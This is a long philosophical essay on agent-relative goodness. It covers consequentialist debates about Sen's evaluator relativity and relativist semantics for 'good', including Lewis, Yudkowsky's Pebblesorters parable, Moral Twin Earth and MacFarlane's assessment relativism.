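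Schroeder had already complained that he could not understand talk of goodness "from a point of view". He finds only one reading natural, on which "from Franz's point of view" works like "Franz believes that". On this reading, something can be good from Franz's point of view without being good at all. He rejects two other readings. The first is that something is good from Sen's point of view when Sen could truly say "it is good". Schroeder objects that if English had a phrase that worked like this, he could say "I published an article in 1982, from Sen's point of view" because Sen published one then, which is nonsense. The second is that claims are true from some points of view and false from others, just as "Jim is taller than Andy" can be true one year and false the next. He objects that points of view should then matter to every claim, but they don't matter to claims like the one about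 Jim's height.

Defining a point of view by a person's attitudes avoids some of this obscurity, because we know what it is to be for or against something. But a critic can reply that "good relative to the lioness" then means little more than "wanted by the lioness", and it is uncontroversial that lionesses want to catch antelopes. Someone who takes this view has to explain why favouring a thing should give it a kind of goodness.

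The two accounts treat the hunt differently. On Fritzson's proposal, a catch is good relative to the lioness because she favours it, and an escape is good relative to the antelope for the same reason. Neither animal needs to judge anything. If the lioness fell ill and lost interest in food, it seems that a catch would no longer be good relative to her, even if she would starve without it. On the fittingness account, her need for food might make it fitting for her to favour a catch whether or not she does. This account is closer to Santayana's appeal to a creature's constitution. Cullity understands responses broadly enough to include actions, so stalking an antelope could count as one, but since a lioness can't ask what anything merits, it is a stretch to say that an antelope merits her stalking it.

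The attitude account therefore suits animals better, but it has trouble with the depressed parent. Because the parent doesn't care about the daughter's success, the account seems to imply that the parent loses nothing by failing to celebrate it. A defender could reply that the relevant attitudes are the ones the parent would have when well, but would then need to explain why those attitudes count and the depressed ones don't. The obvious answer is that the healthy attitudes are fitting, which brings back the rival account.

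### A ranking for each agent

Relative goodness also has a formal definition, which leaves its interpretation open. Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, defines it with an objective function, a rule that assigns a score to every state of affairs. A moral theory is neutral in his sense if it gives all agents the same function to maximise, and relative if it gives different agents different functions. For example, a theory might give Jones a function that gives more weight to the welfare of Jones's children than to that of Smith's, and give Smith a function with the opposite weighting.

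We can say that one outcome is better than another relative to a particular agent, rather than simply better. We can write S₁ >ₓ S₂ for "S₁ is better than S₂ relative to x". When a lioness hunts an antelope, catch > escape relative to the lioness, and escape > catch relative to the antelope. These rankings do not contradict each other, because each is relative to a different agent.

Ranking outcomes relative to agents doesn't guarantee that the rankings will differ between agents. Hammerton (2020), in *Relativized Rankings*, describes a theory on which the better outcome relative to you is the one you would prefer if your preferences were fully informed and coherent. Such rankings are relative to agents by definition, but they would all be the same if everyone's improved preferences converged. Hammerton calls this weak relativity, and reserves "strong" relativity for theories on which different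 rankings are correct for different agents. Strong relativity need not make value depend on attitudes. Someone could hold that a child's injury is worse relative to the child's father because he is the father, whatever he feels about it.

Schroeder objects that a theory with billions of rankings needs a separate list of especially bad acts for every agent, and that someone has to explain why the lists are so similar. Egoism suggests an explanation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Centered Teleology* points out, an egoist thinks that each person should pursue his or her own good, not that everyone should pursue the egoist's. We can put the egoist's preference as "whoever I am, let that person do well". This single preference produces different rankings depending on who "I" refers to.

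Regan uses a similar point to answer a common objection, that a relative theory must treat like cases differently. If we describe the options as helping Tommy and helping John, then Jones and Smith have to do different things. If we describe them as helping your own child and helping somebody else's, they have to do the same thing. But he notes that the formal version does not require such a description. It would also permit a theory that required Jones to value wilderness and Smith to ignore it, with no difference between them to explain why. So a set of rankings by itself does not show that each agent's ranking is the appropriate one for that agent.

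### One torture against two

The idea entered moral philosophy through a debate about consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends on how good its outcome is. Many people think it would be wrong to kill an innocent person even to stop somebody else from killing two. A consequentialist who counts all killings as equally bad has to disagree. In a 1982 article, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen suggested that consequentialists could instead let the value of an outcome depend on the position of the person evaluating it, which he called evaluator relativity.

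Sen (1992), in *Objectivity and Position*, defends the idea by asking why an agent should have to look at an outcome as if he had played no part in it. Othello, who strangled Desdemona, isn't free to see her death as other people can. Critics of consequentialism say that an agent has a special responsibility for his own actions. Sen replies that these actions are part of the outcome, so an agent can take this responsibility into account when he evaluates it. This argument is part of Sen's wider theory that what someone observes from a specified position can be objective.

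Cullity gives an example of how such rankings work. I can stop other people from torturing B and C by torturing A. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every torture scores −1 from a bystander's position. From my position, a torture by somebody else also scores −1, but a torture by me scores −3.

| Outcome | Tortures by me | Tortures by others | Score from my position | Score from a bystander's position |
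|---|---|---|---|---|
| I refuse to torture A | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| I torture A | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Nobody tortures anyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From my position it is better that I refuse, and from the bystander's position it is better that I torture A, though we both think it would be best if there were no torture. If a torture by me scores −w and a torture by anyone else scores −1, then I should refuse to torture one person to prevent n tortures by others whenever w is greater than n. With w at 3, I should refuse if torturing one person would prevent two tortures, and agree if it would prevent four. No finite w can express the view that I should refuse however many tortures I could prevent. That view requires ranking every outcome in which I torture someone below every outcome in which only other people do.

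A consequentialist could also use a neutral ranking to forbid me to torture A, by saying that torturing someone to prevent two tortures is a special kind of act, more than twice as bad as an ordinary torture. But then everyone should prefer that I don't do it, and a bystander who could stop me ought to stop me, even though B and C would then be tortured. Cullity thinks that people who object to torturing A usually believe both that I shouldn't do it and that the bystander shouldn't stop me. No single ranking can justify both claims, because my refusal would have to rank above my torturing A to justify the first and below it to justify the second.

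This won't persuade readers who think the bystander should stop me, but another case doesn't depend on that judgment. Hammerton imagines that I can make sure either that I don't kill someone out of revenge or that you don't. If there is a constraint against killing, I should first make sure that I don't kill, and you should first make sure that you don't. The two killings are of the same kind, so a neutral ranking gives neither of us a reason to put our own conduct first.

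Similar cases have led some philosophers to relativise rankings to times as well. In another of Hammerton's examples, Raskolnikov knows that he will murder several people later this week unless he murders one person now. If the ranking is relative to him but not to a time, he should commit the one murder, since this minimises the number of murders he commits. Those who think he still shouldn't do it need a ranking on which, relative to him now, one murder by him now is worse than several by him later.

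### Regan's reply to Sen

Sen supported evaluator relativity with an analogy. Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south and not from five miles to the east, and both statements can be objectively true. Regan accepts this but thinks it does nothing to explain relative goodness. Different patterns of light reach the two viewers, so they judge different appearances, and we can distinguish each appearance from the judgement about its beauty. Now suppose that Jones's son Tommy breaks his leg. Jones says that this is terrible, and Smith says that it is a shame but not as bad as Jones makes out. Both are describing the same broken leg, and nothing corresponds to the two patterns of light. The way the injury "looks" from Jones's moral position just is Jones's moral judgement.

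Regan says the closest he can come to understanding how the injury could be worse from Jones's position is that Jones ought to care more about it than Smith does. He sets this aside as a rather different idea, but on the fittingness account it is almost exactly what relative badness is. Tommy's broken leg merits more distress from his father than from a neighbour, and we can understand this without any moral equivalent of light. So Regan's objection counts against the comparison with Everest, but not against every way of explaining relative value.

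Consequentialists want to say that an act is right *because* its outcome is good. Regan's other main objection is that "good from Jones's point of view" can't provide this explanation on either of two readings. If the phrase licenses Jones to call an outcome good without qualification, Jones would have to say that Smith acted rightly in producing an inferior outcome, and explain this by an evaluation that Jones thinks is wrong. If it only means "what Jones ought to produce", it repeats the claim that Jones ought to produce the outcome without explaining why.

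Suppose that Jones's evaluations always refer to a position, as judgements about Everest do. When Jones calls Tommy's injury terrible, he means that it is terrible from the position of Tommy's father. But he can say just as truly that it isn't so bad from someone else's position. Regan asks why Jones should act on the first judgement rather than the second. Jones will want to answer that the father's position is his own. Regan replies that this identifies the position Jones happens to occupy, but doesn't explain why he should promote what is good from there.

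The fittingness account offers an answer to this too. What is good relative to Jones is what merits his favour, so it already concerns how he should respond, and one way to respond to an outcome is to produce it. Cullity argues that preference and choice are closely connected. If the outcome of an act, including the act itself, merits my preference over every alternative, then nothing else I could do is more worthy of my choice. Asking why I should act on what merits *my* preference is therefore a little like asking why I should believe what *my* evidence supports. But a judgement about what merits Jones's preference is already close to a judgement about what he should do, so one may suspect that it can't explain why he should do it.

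Regan also describes what would happen if people followed a relative theory. Suppose Jones can help either his own child or Smith's, and asks Smith for advice. The theory requires Jones to help his own child. But it also requires Smith to produce the best outcome relative to Smith, so Smith should advise Jones to help Smith's child, knowing that it would be wrong for Jones to do so.

The theory can also be self-defeating. Suppose Jones and Smith can each give either 2 units of benefit to his own child or 3 units to the other's child, and each counts benefits to his own child double. By Jones's ranking, helping his own child adds 4 and helping Smith's adds 3, so he should help his own whatever Smith does. The same reasoning applies to Smith, so if both do as they should, each child gets 2. If each father had helped the other's child, each child would have got 3. This would have been better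 even by Jones's ranking, with a total of (2 × 3) + 3 = 9 instead of (2 × 2) + 2 = 6.

Hammerton replies that a relative ranking can include more than the welfare of one's children. It could rank Smith's manipulating Jones into acting wrongly as worse, relative to Smith, than Jones's not helping Smith's child. It could also rank outcomes in which the fathers cooperate above those in which they don't, whenever following the theory separately would leave both of them worse off by their own rankings. Hammerton admits that this second change looks ad hoc and moves the theory closer to a neutral one. If we have to keep adjusting the rankings to fit the advice we wanted, it is harder to believe that we learned the advice from them. But these are difficulties for a morality that tells people to maximise relative goodness, and the parents in Cullity's example aren't maximising anything, since one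 of them is just pleased about a job.

### Is it always permissible to do what is best?

Some defenders of relative rankings, including the philosopher Douglas Portmore, think these rankings preserve what is most attractive in consequentialism, the idea that it can never be wrong to bring about the best available outcome. This idea seems right, and if "best" can mean best relative to the agent, these defenders can apparently accept it and still say that I shouldn't torture A.

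Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, argues that the principle "It is always permissible for anyone to do what is best" is false on one version of the view, where "best" refers to whatever is best relative to the speaker, as "here" refers to where the speaker is. Suppose Franz, Hans and Jens each rank a murder of their own as worse than one murder by each of the other two, and Hans can stop Franz and Jens from committing murder only by murdering someone himself. When Franz states the principle, it permits Hans to commit the murder, because the best outcome relative to Franz is the one in which Franz commits no murder. But the rankings were meant to support the judgement that Hans shouldn't do this, and Franz accepts that judgement too. The same problem arises for every other speaker.

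Each of them can truly say "It is always permissible for *me* to do what is best", but that doesn't help. As Schroeder remarks, everyone can truly say "I am here now", but it doesn't follow that everyone is here now.

A defender can avoid this result by letting "best" mean best relative to whoever is acting. The principle then permits Hans to do what is best relative to Hans, and doesn't forbid anything it should allow. But Schroeder argued in 2007 that this isn't the principle people found attractive. They took the original to imply that there is a single ranking of outcomes, and that everyone is permitted to bring about whatever ranks highest. The revised principle keeps the word "best" but denies this, much as an atheist who used "God" to mean a wristwatch could agree that God exists without becoming a theist.

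One of Hammerton's two kinds of defense of relative value is that we already talk about it. If a parent in a flood rescues two strangers' children instead of her own, someone might say that from her position as a parent she should have seen her own child's drowning as worse. The speaker is blaming her, so "worse" can't just mean worse for her own interests. This is only weak evidence that people ordinarily speak of relative value, because the speaker could also mean that she should have cared more about her own child, or that she had a stronger duty to save her own child.

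The better answer is that we don't need a word for relative value if we have good reason to believe in it. Someone who thinks that good things are those that merit favour, and that some things merit more favour from some people than from others, is already committed to relative value. Schroeder anticipates this answer and replies that it conflicts with the torture example. If an outcome is neutrally better when *everyone* should prefer it, then whatever is neutrally better is also better relative to me. But torturing A was meant to be neutrally better, since it reduces the number of tortures, and also worse relative to me, which this definition of neutral value rules out.

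We can avoid this in at least two ways. Michael Smith, whose view Hammerton reports, distinguishes two kinds of features that make things good. If a falling tree narrowly misses a child, everyone can appreciate that a child has escaped injury. If she is my child, I can also appreciate that *my* child has escaped. We can call the first feature neutral and the second relative. The smaller number of tortures is a neutral feature in favour of torturing A, and my being the torturer is a relative feature against it, which may outweigh the neutral one in my ranking.

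Cullity objects that the neutrally best outcome may not rank first for anyone. Two runners who have both tried their hardest may deserve the prize equally, so that a tie would be neutrally best, even though each should prefer to win. He prefers to define neutral value by what merits favour from an impartial spectator. On this definition, a tie can be neutrally better without being better relative to either runner, and the torture of A can be neutrally better without being better relative to me. The spectator has to be *properly* impartial, since even a despot who inflicts suffering on people at random is impartial in a way. What proper impartiality requires varies with the situation. The definition therefore distinguishes neutral from relative value, but we can't use it to discover what is neutrally good without making further judgements of value.

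With this distinction, a defender can also use Cullity's independent argument for the revised principle. If the outcome of my act merits my preference over every alternative, then the act is at least as worthy of choice as any other, and so must be permissible. This is a good argument, but it doesn't restore the original appeal of consequentialism, which came from the thought that nobody could reasonably object to my making the world as good as possible. When I refuse to torture A, B can object that I have left the world worse than I could have made it, and B is right by the neutral ranking. So Schroeder's objection to borrowing the original principle's appeal stands, although it doesn't show that there is no relative goodness.

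### Goodness or a record of reasons

Scanlon (2001), in *Sen and Consequentialism*, distinguishes foundational from representational consequentialism, which are easy to confuse here. Foundational consequentialism starts with a notion of value and uses it to explain rights, duties and what it is right to do. If a relative ranking is only representational, it can match our views about right and wrong perfectly without explaining any of them.

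The ranking in the torture example seems to represent what I should prefer rather than explain it. If all I know about being better relative to me is that it goes with what I should prefer, then saying that the outcome in which I refuse is better relative to me doesn't usefully explain why I should prefer it. Cullity thinks instead that the strong reasons not to torture A make it fitting for me to prefer the outcome in which I don't, and that this is why the outcome ranks higher for me. He adds that an explanation in terms of my ranking would be oddly self-regarding. It would make the wrongness of torturing A depend on the value of a world without torture by me, when it seems to depend on the respect that A deserves.

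Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, argues more generally that the relativity Sen placed in the theory of value belongs instead to practical reasoning, our reasoning about what to do. He uses an example from Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*, in which Captain Vere condemns an innocent sailor to death. The philosopher Peter Winch said that he could not have done what Vere did, but that in a sense Vere acted rightly. Thomas adapts the case so that both men see the same values in the situation and still reach different conclusions about what they must do. On this approach, the bystander and I can agree that two tortures are worse than one and differ only in what we have reason to do about it.

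This is also closer to how parents think. Regan observes that people who favour their own children don't usually claim, even from their own point of view, that a benefit to their child is a greater good than the same benefit to a neighbour's. They admit that it would be just as good if the neighbour's child had it, and they help their own anyway. Schroeder suspects that relative value got into philosophy because Thomas Nagel treated every reason as a reason to promote some state of affairs. If I alone have a reason to promote a state of affairs, we might infer that it is good relative to me. But someone who thinks that I simply have a reason not to torture people need not infer this.

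The parents' case is harder to treat in this way. When I hear my daughter's news, she already has the job, so I can't promote that outcome and there may be nothing for me to do. Even so, her success merits a response from me that it doesn't merit from you. We could say that I have more reason to be glad, but only if we restrict which reasons count. If someone paid me to be glad about your son's job, I would have a reason to be glad, perhaps a stronger one than I have in my daughter's case, but the payment wouldn't make his success any better relative to me. A relative ranking therefore reflects at most what the outcomes themselves merit from an agent, not everything the agent has reason to prefer.

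Whether relative goodness is a kind of goodness depends on what goodness is. If Moore was right that goodness is indefinable, and a thing is simply good or not, it is hard to see what could make it good relative to one person and not another. But if being good goes together with meriting favour, as Cullity thinks, then relative goodness is as much a kind of goodness as neutral goodness is, because both depend on what response a thing merits and differ only in whose response it is. The link with merit also answers the comparison with orange, since being orange is not a matter of meriting anything.

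But an account of this kind supports relativism less than it seems to, because goodness relative to each animal is compatible with a neutral ranking of the hunt's outcomes. A catch might merit favour from the lioness and an escape might merit it from the antelope, and a properly impartial spectator might still prefer one of the two. To show that there is no neutral ranking, a relativist would have to argue that no outcome merits such a spectator's preference.

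## Relativist accounts of value words, and whether they lose the disagreement

Relativism about value is a thesis about the ordinary word "good". Suppose the lioness and the antelope could give their opinions of the hunt. The lioness says, "A catch would be good," and the antelope says, "A catch would not be good." Whether he contradicts her depends on what "good" means when each of them uses it. Relativists, and some philosophers who reject the label, have given several accounts of what it means. If both animals can be right, each account has to explain how they can also disagree.

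### Standards that change with the speaker

On the simplest account, "good" contains a hidden reference to the speaker. The lioness's sentence is true if a catch ranks high by her standards, and the antelope's is true if it doesn't rank high by his. "Good" would then work like "I" or "local", which refer to different people or places depending on who uses them. Philosophers call such words indexicals, and Kölbel (2003), in *Faultless Disagreement*, calls this theory indexical relativism. The theory easily explains why neither animal is mistaken.

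In *Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane (2014) gives a simple test for words of this kind. If Abe in Anchorage calls a bar local, Sam in Savannah can say, "I agree, but it isn't local to me." If Sam said, "I disagree, though it may be local to you," we would think Sam had misunderstood. The reverse holds for "tasty." "I disagree, though it may be tasty to you" sounds fine, and "I agree, but it's not tasty to me" sounds terrible.

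"Good" passes the test in some conversations but not in others. The antelope could say, "I agree, but it wouldn't be good for me," and the lioness would understand him. The case is different for the two people who disagree over whether it is good that some people get pleasure from violent pornography. If one of them said, "I agree that it's good, but it isn't good by my standards," the other wouldn't know what to make of it. So the indexical theory works best where "good" means "good for me".

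The *lost-disagreement objection* generalises from the cases where the theory works badly:

1. Some people with different standards disagree when one says that a thing is good and the other says that it is not.
2. If "good" refers to the speaker's standards, both of their claims can be true, and each can accept the other's claim without giving up their own.
3. People who can do that do not disagree.
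4. So "good" does not always refer to the speaker's standards.

Russell's pigeon-pie argument is an early version of this objection, and Tersman cites another from a 1912 book by Moore. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, compares the speakers to two people, one who says "My name is John" and another who says "My name is not John". The objection doesn't apply when the parties share standards. For example, two lionesses who both want the easiest catch can contradict each other about which antelope to chase.

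One reply is to deny premise 3 and treat disagreement as a clash of attitudes rather than of claims. Another is to say that "good" refers to standards shared by everyone in the conversation. The philosopher Keith DeRose defends a similar view of the word "know", on which speakers in a conversation share a single scoreboard that records the current standard. When two people have no standard in common, we can suppose they are trying to establish one. MacFarlane thinks this works fairly well within a conversation but not beyond it. When he was ten, he used to say that fish sticks were delicious. He now disagrees with his past self, but the two aren't in a conversation. The same is true of anyone who disagrees with an ancient author's defence of slavery.

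Perhaps the person who says "No" is rejecting something other than the claim. If I tell you that your wife is very beautiful, you might say, "No, we're not married." MacFarlane answers that you don't go on to deny that she is beautiful, whereas people who differ about what is tasty do deny the sentence they have just heard. People who differ about what is good also deny the sentence they have heard.

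A defender of the indexical theory could also say that the disagreement is an illusion, but this would remove much of the theory's appeal. Its supporters object to neutral value because it implies that one side in every dispute is mistaken about what is good, but if the disagreement is an illusion, both sides are mistaken about what their own words mean.

The theory also has trouble with people who change their minds. Kölbel imagines believing on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, and also that he prefers Matisse. On Tuesday he looks at some paintings, and by Wednesday he no longer thinks Matisse is better. He now wants to say that his belief about Matisse was false and his belief about his own preference was true. If "better" just means "preferred by me", he can't, because these were the same belief, and it was true. Similarly, a former slaveholder who comes to think slavery is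 bad wants to say that he was wrong, but under the theory he can say only that his standards have changed.

### What we would be disposed to value

A relativist can avoid some of these problems by referring to what the members of a group would value in better conditions, instead of what one speaker values now. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first presented in 1989), David Lewis proposes that something of the appropriate kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value a thing, in his sense, is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away desires the cigarette without valuing it. The ideal condition is full imaginative acquaintance, which means imagining as vividly and thoroughly as possible what the thing would be like. Someone who has never had a close friend might value friendship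 only after imagining it fully.

Lewis calls his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but he holds that we can be wrong about value. If we would all value friendship once fully acquainted with it, then friendship is a value, and a friendless person who thinks otherwise is mistaken.

What Lewis's theory implies depends on who "we" are. If "we" means only the speaker, the theory is the indexical theory with better-informed attitudes. If it means everybody, a single person with unusual dispositions could prevent friendship from being a value. Lewis thinks that speakers needn't choose in advance. Someone who calls a thing a value claims that all of humanity would be disposed to value it, or failing that nearly everyone, or failing that the people in the conversation, or at least the speaker. The speaker gives up the larger claims only when someone shows that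 they are false. Whether value is relative or absolute therefore depends on whether people's dispositions differ.

If the lioness spoke in this way, she would first claim that she and the antelope would both value a catch if they imagined it fully. The antelope would rightly deny this, since imagining it fully probably wouldn't make him want to want to be eaten. She would then retreat to a claim only about lions, which he could accept. So they do disagree, but only until each learns what the other is like.

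Some arguments about value end when a speaker retreats to a relative claim. A person who insists that a film is wonderful may finish by saying that it's wonderful if you like that sort of thing. But suppose one population would value mercy above honour on full acquaintance, and another would value honour above mercy. A member of each could know this and still want to deny what the other says. On Lewis's theory, once they have retreated to claims about their own populations, they have nothing left to deny. The lost-disagreement objection therefore still applies between populations, just as it does between two speakers with different standards, although it no longer applies within a population.

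Lewis has a related worry. He says his theory does not quite imply that cruelty would have been a value if we had been disposed to value it, "but it comes too close for comfort". We could block the implication by stipulating that "we would be disposed" refers to our actual dispositions, so that we judge the cruel people we might have been by our own dispositions, not theirs. But this doesn't help with actual people who are disposed to value cruelty, because they can judge us by their dispositions.

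Michael Smith's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), written for the same symposium, argues that the stipulation doesn't help much with imaginary people either. Smith can say that he dislikes the person he would have been if he had not cared about justice. But that person would have disliked him for caring about anyone else, and if neither attitude has a justification, both are arbitrary. Smith compares them to the attitudes of people who love different cities. Someone from Leningrad may dislike Berliners, but it would be absurd to disapprove of a Berliner for not wanting to live in Leningrad, because the Berliner has made no mistake. If caring about justice were like loving Leningrad, disapproving of people who care only for themselves would be equally absurd.

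Smith therefore replaces "we" in the theory with all rational creatures. On his version, an act is right if an agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to valid principles of reason. One such principle might be that if I can relieve someone's pain, doing so is desirable, other things being equal. Anyone who reasoned correctly would accept the same principles, so people who differ about what is right are making claims about the same thing, and they can't both be correct.

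However, there may be no such principles. Smith says that all judgements that an act is right would then strictly speaking be false, unless we revised our idea of rightness, and he would consider revising it in a relativist direction. So on his theory people really do disagree whether or not there are such principles, but some of their judgements are true only if there are. On Lewis's theory, by contrast, many judgements are still true if people's dispositions differ, but some people who seem to contradict each other don't.

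Smith's comparison with Leningrad may also exaggerate how much depends on reason. The selfish person leaves other people to suffer and the Berliner doesn't, and someone could disapprove of selfishness on that ground without believing that selfish people reason badly. Smith quotes Simon Blackburn, who thinks that wanting to reduce every vice to unreasonableness is an occupational hazard of professional thinkers. But this point is about disapproval, and it doesn't supply a claim for Lewis's two populations to disagree about.

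### Pebblesorters and Moral Twin Earth

In the accounts discussed so far, what "good" refers to depends on the attitudes or dispositions of whoever uses it. Alternatively, a community's word may refer to one fixed thing, and other communities may have a similar word for something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, uses a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, to defend a view like this.

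The Pebblesorters are an imaginary species whose purpose in life is to arrange pebbles in heaps of the correct size. The reader can see that the correct sizes are the prime numbers, but the Pebblesorters argue about large heaps. Heaps of 91 were once fashionable, and later it was fashionable to condemn them. Saying "13!" is a good objection to such a heap, because 91 is 7 × 13. But a school of Heap Relativists replies that counting it as a good objection is only another convention. They take the long history of disagreement as proof that nothing makes a heap of 91 really incorrect. If "correct" refers to being prime, they are wrong, and would be even if every Pebblesorter agreed with them.

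Yudkowsky holds that human beings and Pebblesorters don't disagree about what is good. The human word "good" refers to something complicated that includes saving lives, and the Pebblesorters' word refers to something else. The two species could agree about which heaps are prime and which actions save lives, but each acts on what its own word refers to. He denies that this makes him a relativist, because what is good doesn't depend on who is asking. If a drug made all of us want to sort pebbles, sorting pebbles would not become good, just as 91 would not become prime if the Pebblesorters came to like it.

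On this view the lioness and the antelope speak different languages that each happen to have a word pronounced "good". Hers might refer to what keeps lions alive, and his to what keeps antelopes alive. Both their sentences are then true, and he hasn't denied what she said. The indexical theory gives the same result for a different reason. If the lioness lost her appetite, an indexical "good" would refer to whatever met her new standards, while a word with a fixed reference would still refer to what keeps lions alive.

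The view's implications for people who differ are less clear. If all human beings refer to the same thing by "good", then they can disagree about it, and at least one side of each dispute is wrong. But if what a person refers to depends on which considerations would move that person, then two people who differ deeply enough refer to different things and don't disagree, like a human being and a Pebblesorter. The parable doesn't settle how different two people have to be for this to happen.

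Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment in which it is much harder to believe that the parties don't disagree. Their target is realists who think that moral words refer to natural properties, the sort that science can study. As *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains, these realists need an account of how moral words get their reference. Perhaps "right" refers to whatever property of actions causally regulates our practices of praise and blame. If we tend to praise actions that maximise happiness, then "right" refers to maximising happiness.

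The inhabitants of an imaginary planet, Moral Twin Earth, also use the word "right" when they praise actions and decide what to do, but a different property regulates their practices, such as keeping to certain duties. In a case where breaking a promise would make people happier, a visitor from Earth says that it would be right to break it, and a Twin Earther says that it would not. On the realist's account, they are referring to different properties, so both can be speaking the truth. But it seems obvious that they disagree.

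Horgan and Timmons modelled their case on Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where the lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Putnam thought that people there would use "water" to refer to their own liquid. If one of them says "Water isn't H₂O" and one of us says that it is, most people readily accept that the two speakers don't disagree. Geirsson (2014) points out in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms* that Horgan and Timmons rely on the intuition that the moral case is different, and that the inhabitants of the two planets could have genuine moral disagreements if they met.

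The lost-disagreement objection is therefore a problem for some realists as well as for relativists, and it may also be one for theories like Lewis's. Gert's *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* describes how Sean Holland extended the argument to accounts that define moral properties by the responses they produce in us, as one might define red by how red things look. If the two planets' inhabitants respond differently, such accounts also give their words different references.

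We hear a disagreement on Moral Twin Earth but not between ourselves and the Pebblesorters because the two stories lead us to translate differently. Both peoples use their word to guide their lives, so that can't explain the difference. The Twin Earthers praise, blame and keep promises, so we naturally translate their word as "right". The Pebblesorters care about something that we find pointless and can describe in a single word of our own, so we naturally translate theirs as "prime". But if a Pebblesorter proposed to demolish a hospital for its gravel and said, "This is what we ought to do," many people who had been content with "prime" would want to say, "No, it isn't." Intuitions that change this easily with how the story is told are weak evidence about reference.

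They may be better evidence that something remains at issue after everyone knows what the words refer to. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes a hypothetical visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows everything about what is right and everything about what has the property that the Twin Earthers call "right". The visitor still has to decide which body of knowledge to consult. Yudkowsky could reply that this is just the question of what the visitor *should* do, and that "should" already has its human meaning. A Twin Earther could give the same reply word for word and do the opposite. Their claims are compatible, but Yudkowsky and the Twin Earther can't both get their way about the hospital or the promise.

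### Truth that depends on who is judging

On the remaining approach, the lioness and the antelope disagree about a single proposition, that a catch would be good. She believes it and he disbelieves it, and it is true from her standpoint and false from his. Kölbel and MacFarlane have both developed theories of this kind, mainly for words like "tasty", although Kölbel includes moral value among the topics they might apply to.

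Kölbel wants to allow for *faultless disagreement*, in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. There is a short argument that this can't happen. If a catch would be good, the antelope believes something untrue, and if it wouldn't be good, the lioness does. It is a mistake to believe something untrue, so either way one of them has made a mistake. None of the argument's premises is about neutral value, and it would work just as well for sardines or paintings.

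Kölbel gives up the principle that it is always a mistake to believe something untrue. He holds instead that people make a mistake when they believe something that is untrue in their own perspective, where a perspective is a rule that assigns truth or falsehood to every proposition. Everybody's perspective assigns the same truth value to a proposition about how many chairs are in a room, but perspectives can differ on whether sardines are tasty. People can still make mistakes about such matters. Kölbel imagines Bob, who thinks that Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling, but only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. A photograph might show him that his belief was false even in his own perspective.

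MacFarlane argues that one person can accept a proposition and another reject it without the two disagreeing. Suppose that a proposition can be true at one time and false at another. You accept at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting, and I reject the same proposition at 3 p.m., after Joe has stood up. We don't disagree, because each of us was concerned with a different time. The philosopher Ragnar Francén makes a similar objection to Kölbel. If Kant says that it is wrong to punish an innocent man and the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart denies it, they may not disagree either, since they could both accept that the punishment is wrong from Kant's moral perspective and not wrong from Smart's.

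MacFarlane's solution is to make the accuracy of a belief depend on the standards of whoever assesses it, rather than those of whoever holds it. The lioness and the antelope each assess the other's belief by their own standards.

| | Assessed by the lioness | Assessed by the antelope |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief that a catch would be good | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| His belief that it would not be good | Inaccurate | Accurate |

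Neither column contains two accurate beliefs, so no assessor can say that both animals are right. The animals disagree in this sense, which MacFarlane calls preclusion of joint accuracy. But each belief is accurate as assessed by the animal that holds it, whereas in a dispute about the number of chairs in a room, the verdicts don't change with the assessor.

MacFarlane avoids the phrase "faultless disagreement" because it has several meanings. Two scientists with different evidence may both be justified in their incompatible beliefs about the age of the earth, but we don't need relativism to explain that. And nobody can coherently say, "I disagree with you, but what you believe is true." His theory allows two people to each think the other's belief inaccurate while both obey the rules for belief and assertion. These rules require people not to assert what is untrue from their current standpoint,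 and to retract earlier assertions that are untrue from it. The former slaveholder can therefore say that he used to be wrong, which he couldn't say on the indexical theory. But if he returns to his old standards, the same rules require him to retract his condemnation of slavery.

"Good" probably doesn't resemble "tasty" closely enough for this theory to fit it. MacFarlane observes that it would be bizarre to say, "I've never been able to stand the taste of durian. Might it be tasty?" But a tennis player could sensibly say, "I've always wanted to win this. Would it be good if I did?" Kölbel suggests that we learn which topics permit faultless disagreement when we learn to speak. Adults who dislike chocolate ice cream will usually let a child believe that it is delicious, but they are less likely to let him believe that it is good to hit his sister. By Kölbel's own test, then, much of what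 we say about value doesn't belong with matters of taste.

A more general objection is that this kind of disagreement gives nobody a reason to change their mind. Carter, in *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision*, quotes an example from James Dreier, who invents the word "throbby" for how things are when one has a headache. I say, "It's throbby in here." You feel fine, so from your standpoint my claim is inaccurate, and you challenge it. I clutch my head and reach for the ibuprofen, which shows that from my standpoint the claim is accurate. This meets all of MacFarlane's conditions for disagreement, but the only difference between us is that I have a headache and you don't. Carter concludes that if an apparent disagreement can never rationally require either party to revise a belief, we should doubt whether it is a disagreement.

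Kölbel can't easily reject this. He accepts that people see a point in arguing because they assume that only one of two conflicting beliefs can be correct. When the lioness tells the antelope that his belief is false, she means that it is false by standards he doesn't share and has no reason to adopt. The antelope can agree with her about that and still keep his belief.

MacFarlane answers that perhaps words like "funny" and "tasty" exist to provoke controversy, because controversy is uncomfortable and people will change their tastes to escape it. We want others to laugh at our jokes and to tell us jokes we enjoy, and "That's not funny" puts more pressure on them than "That doesn't amuse me." This explains how "funny" differs from "throbby", since people don't want others to share their headaches. But the explanation relies on what speakers want from each other, and they can want that whatever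 their words mean. It also doesn't help with the hunt, because neither animal could come to share the other's standpoint and remain the kind of animal it is.

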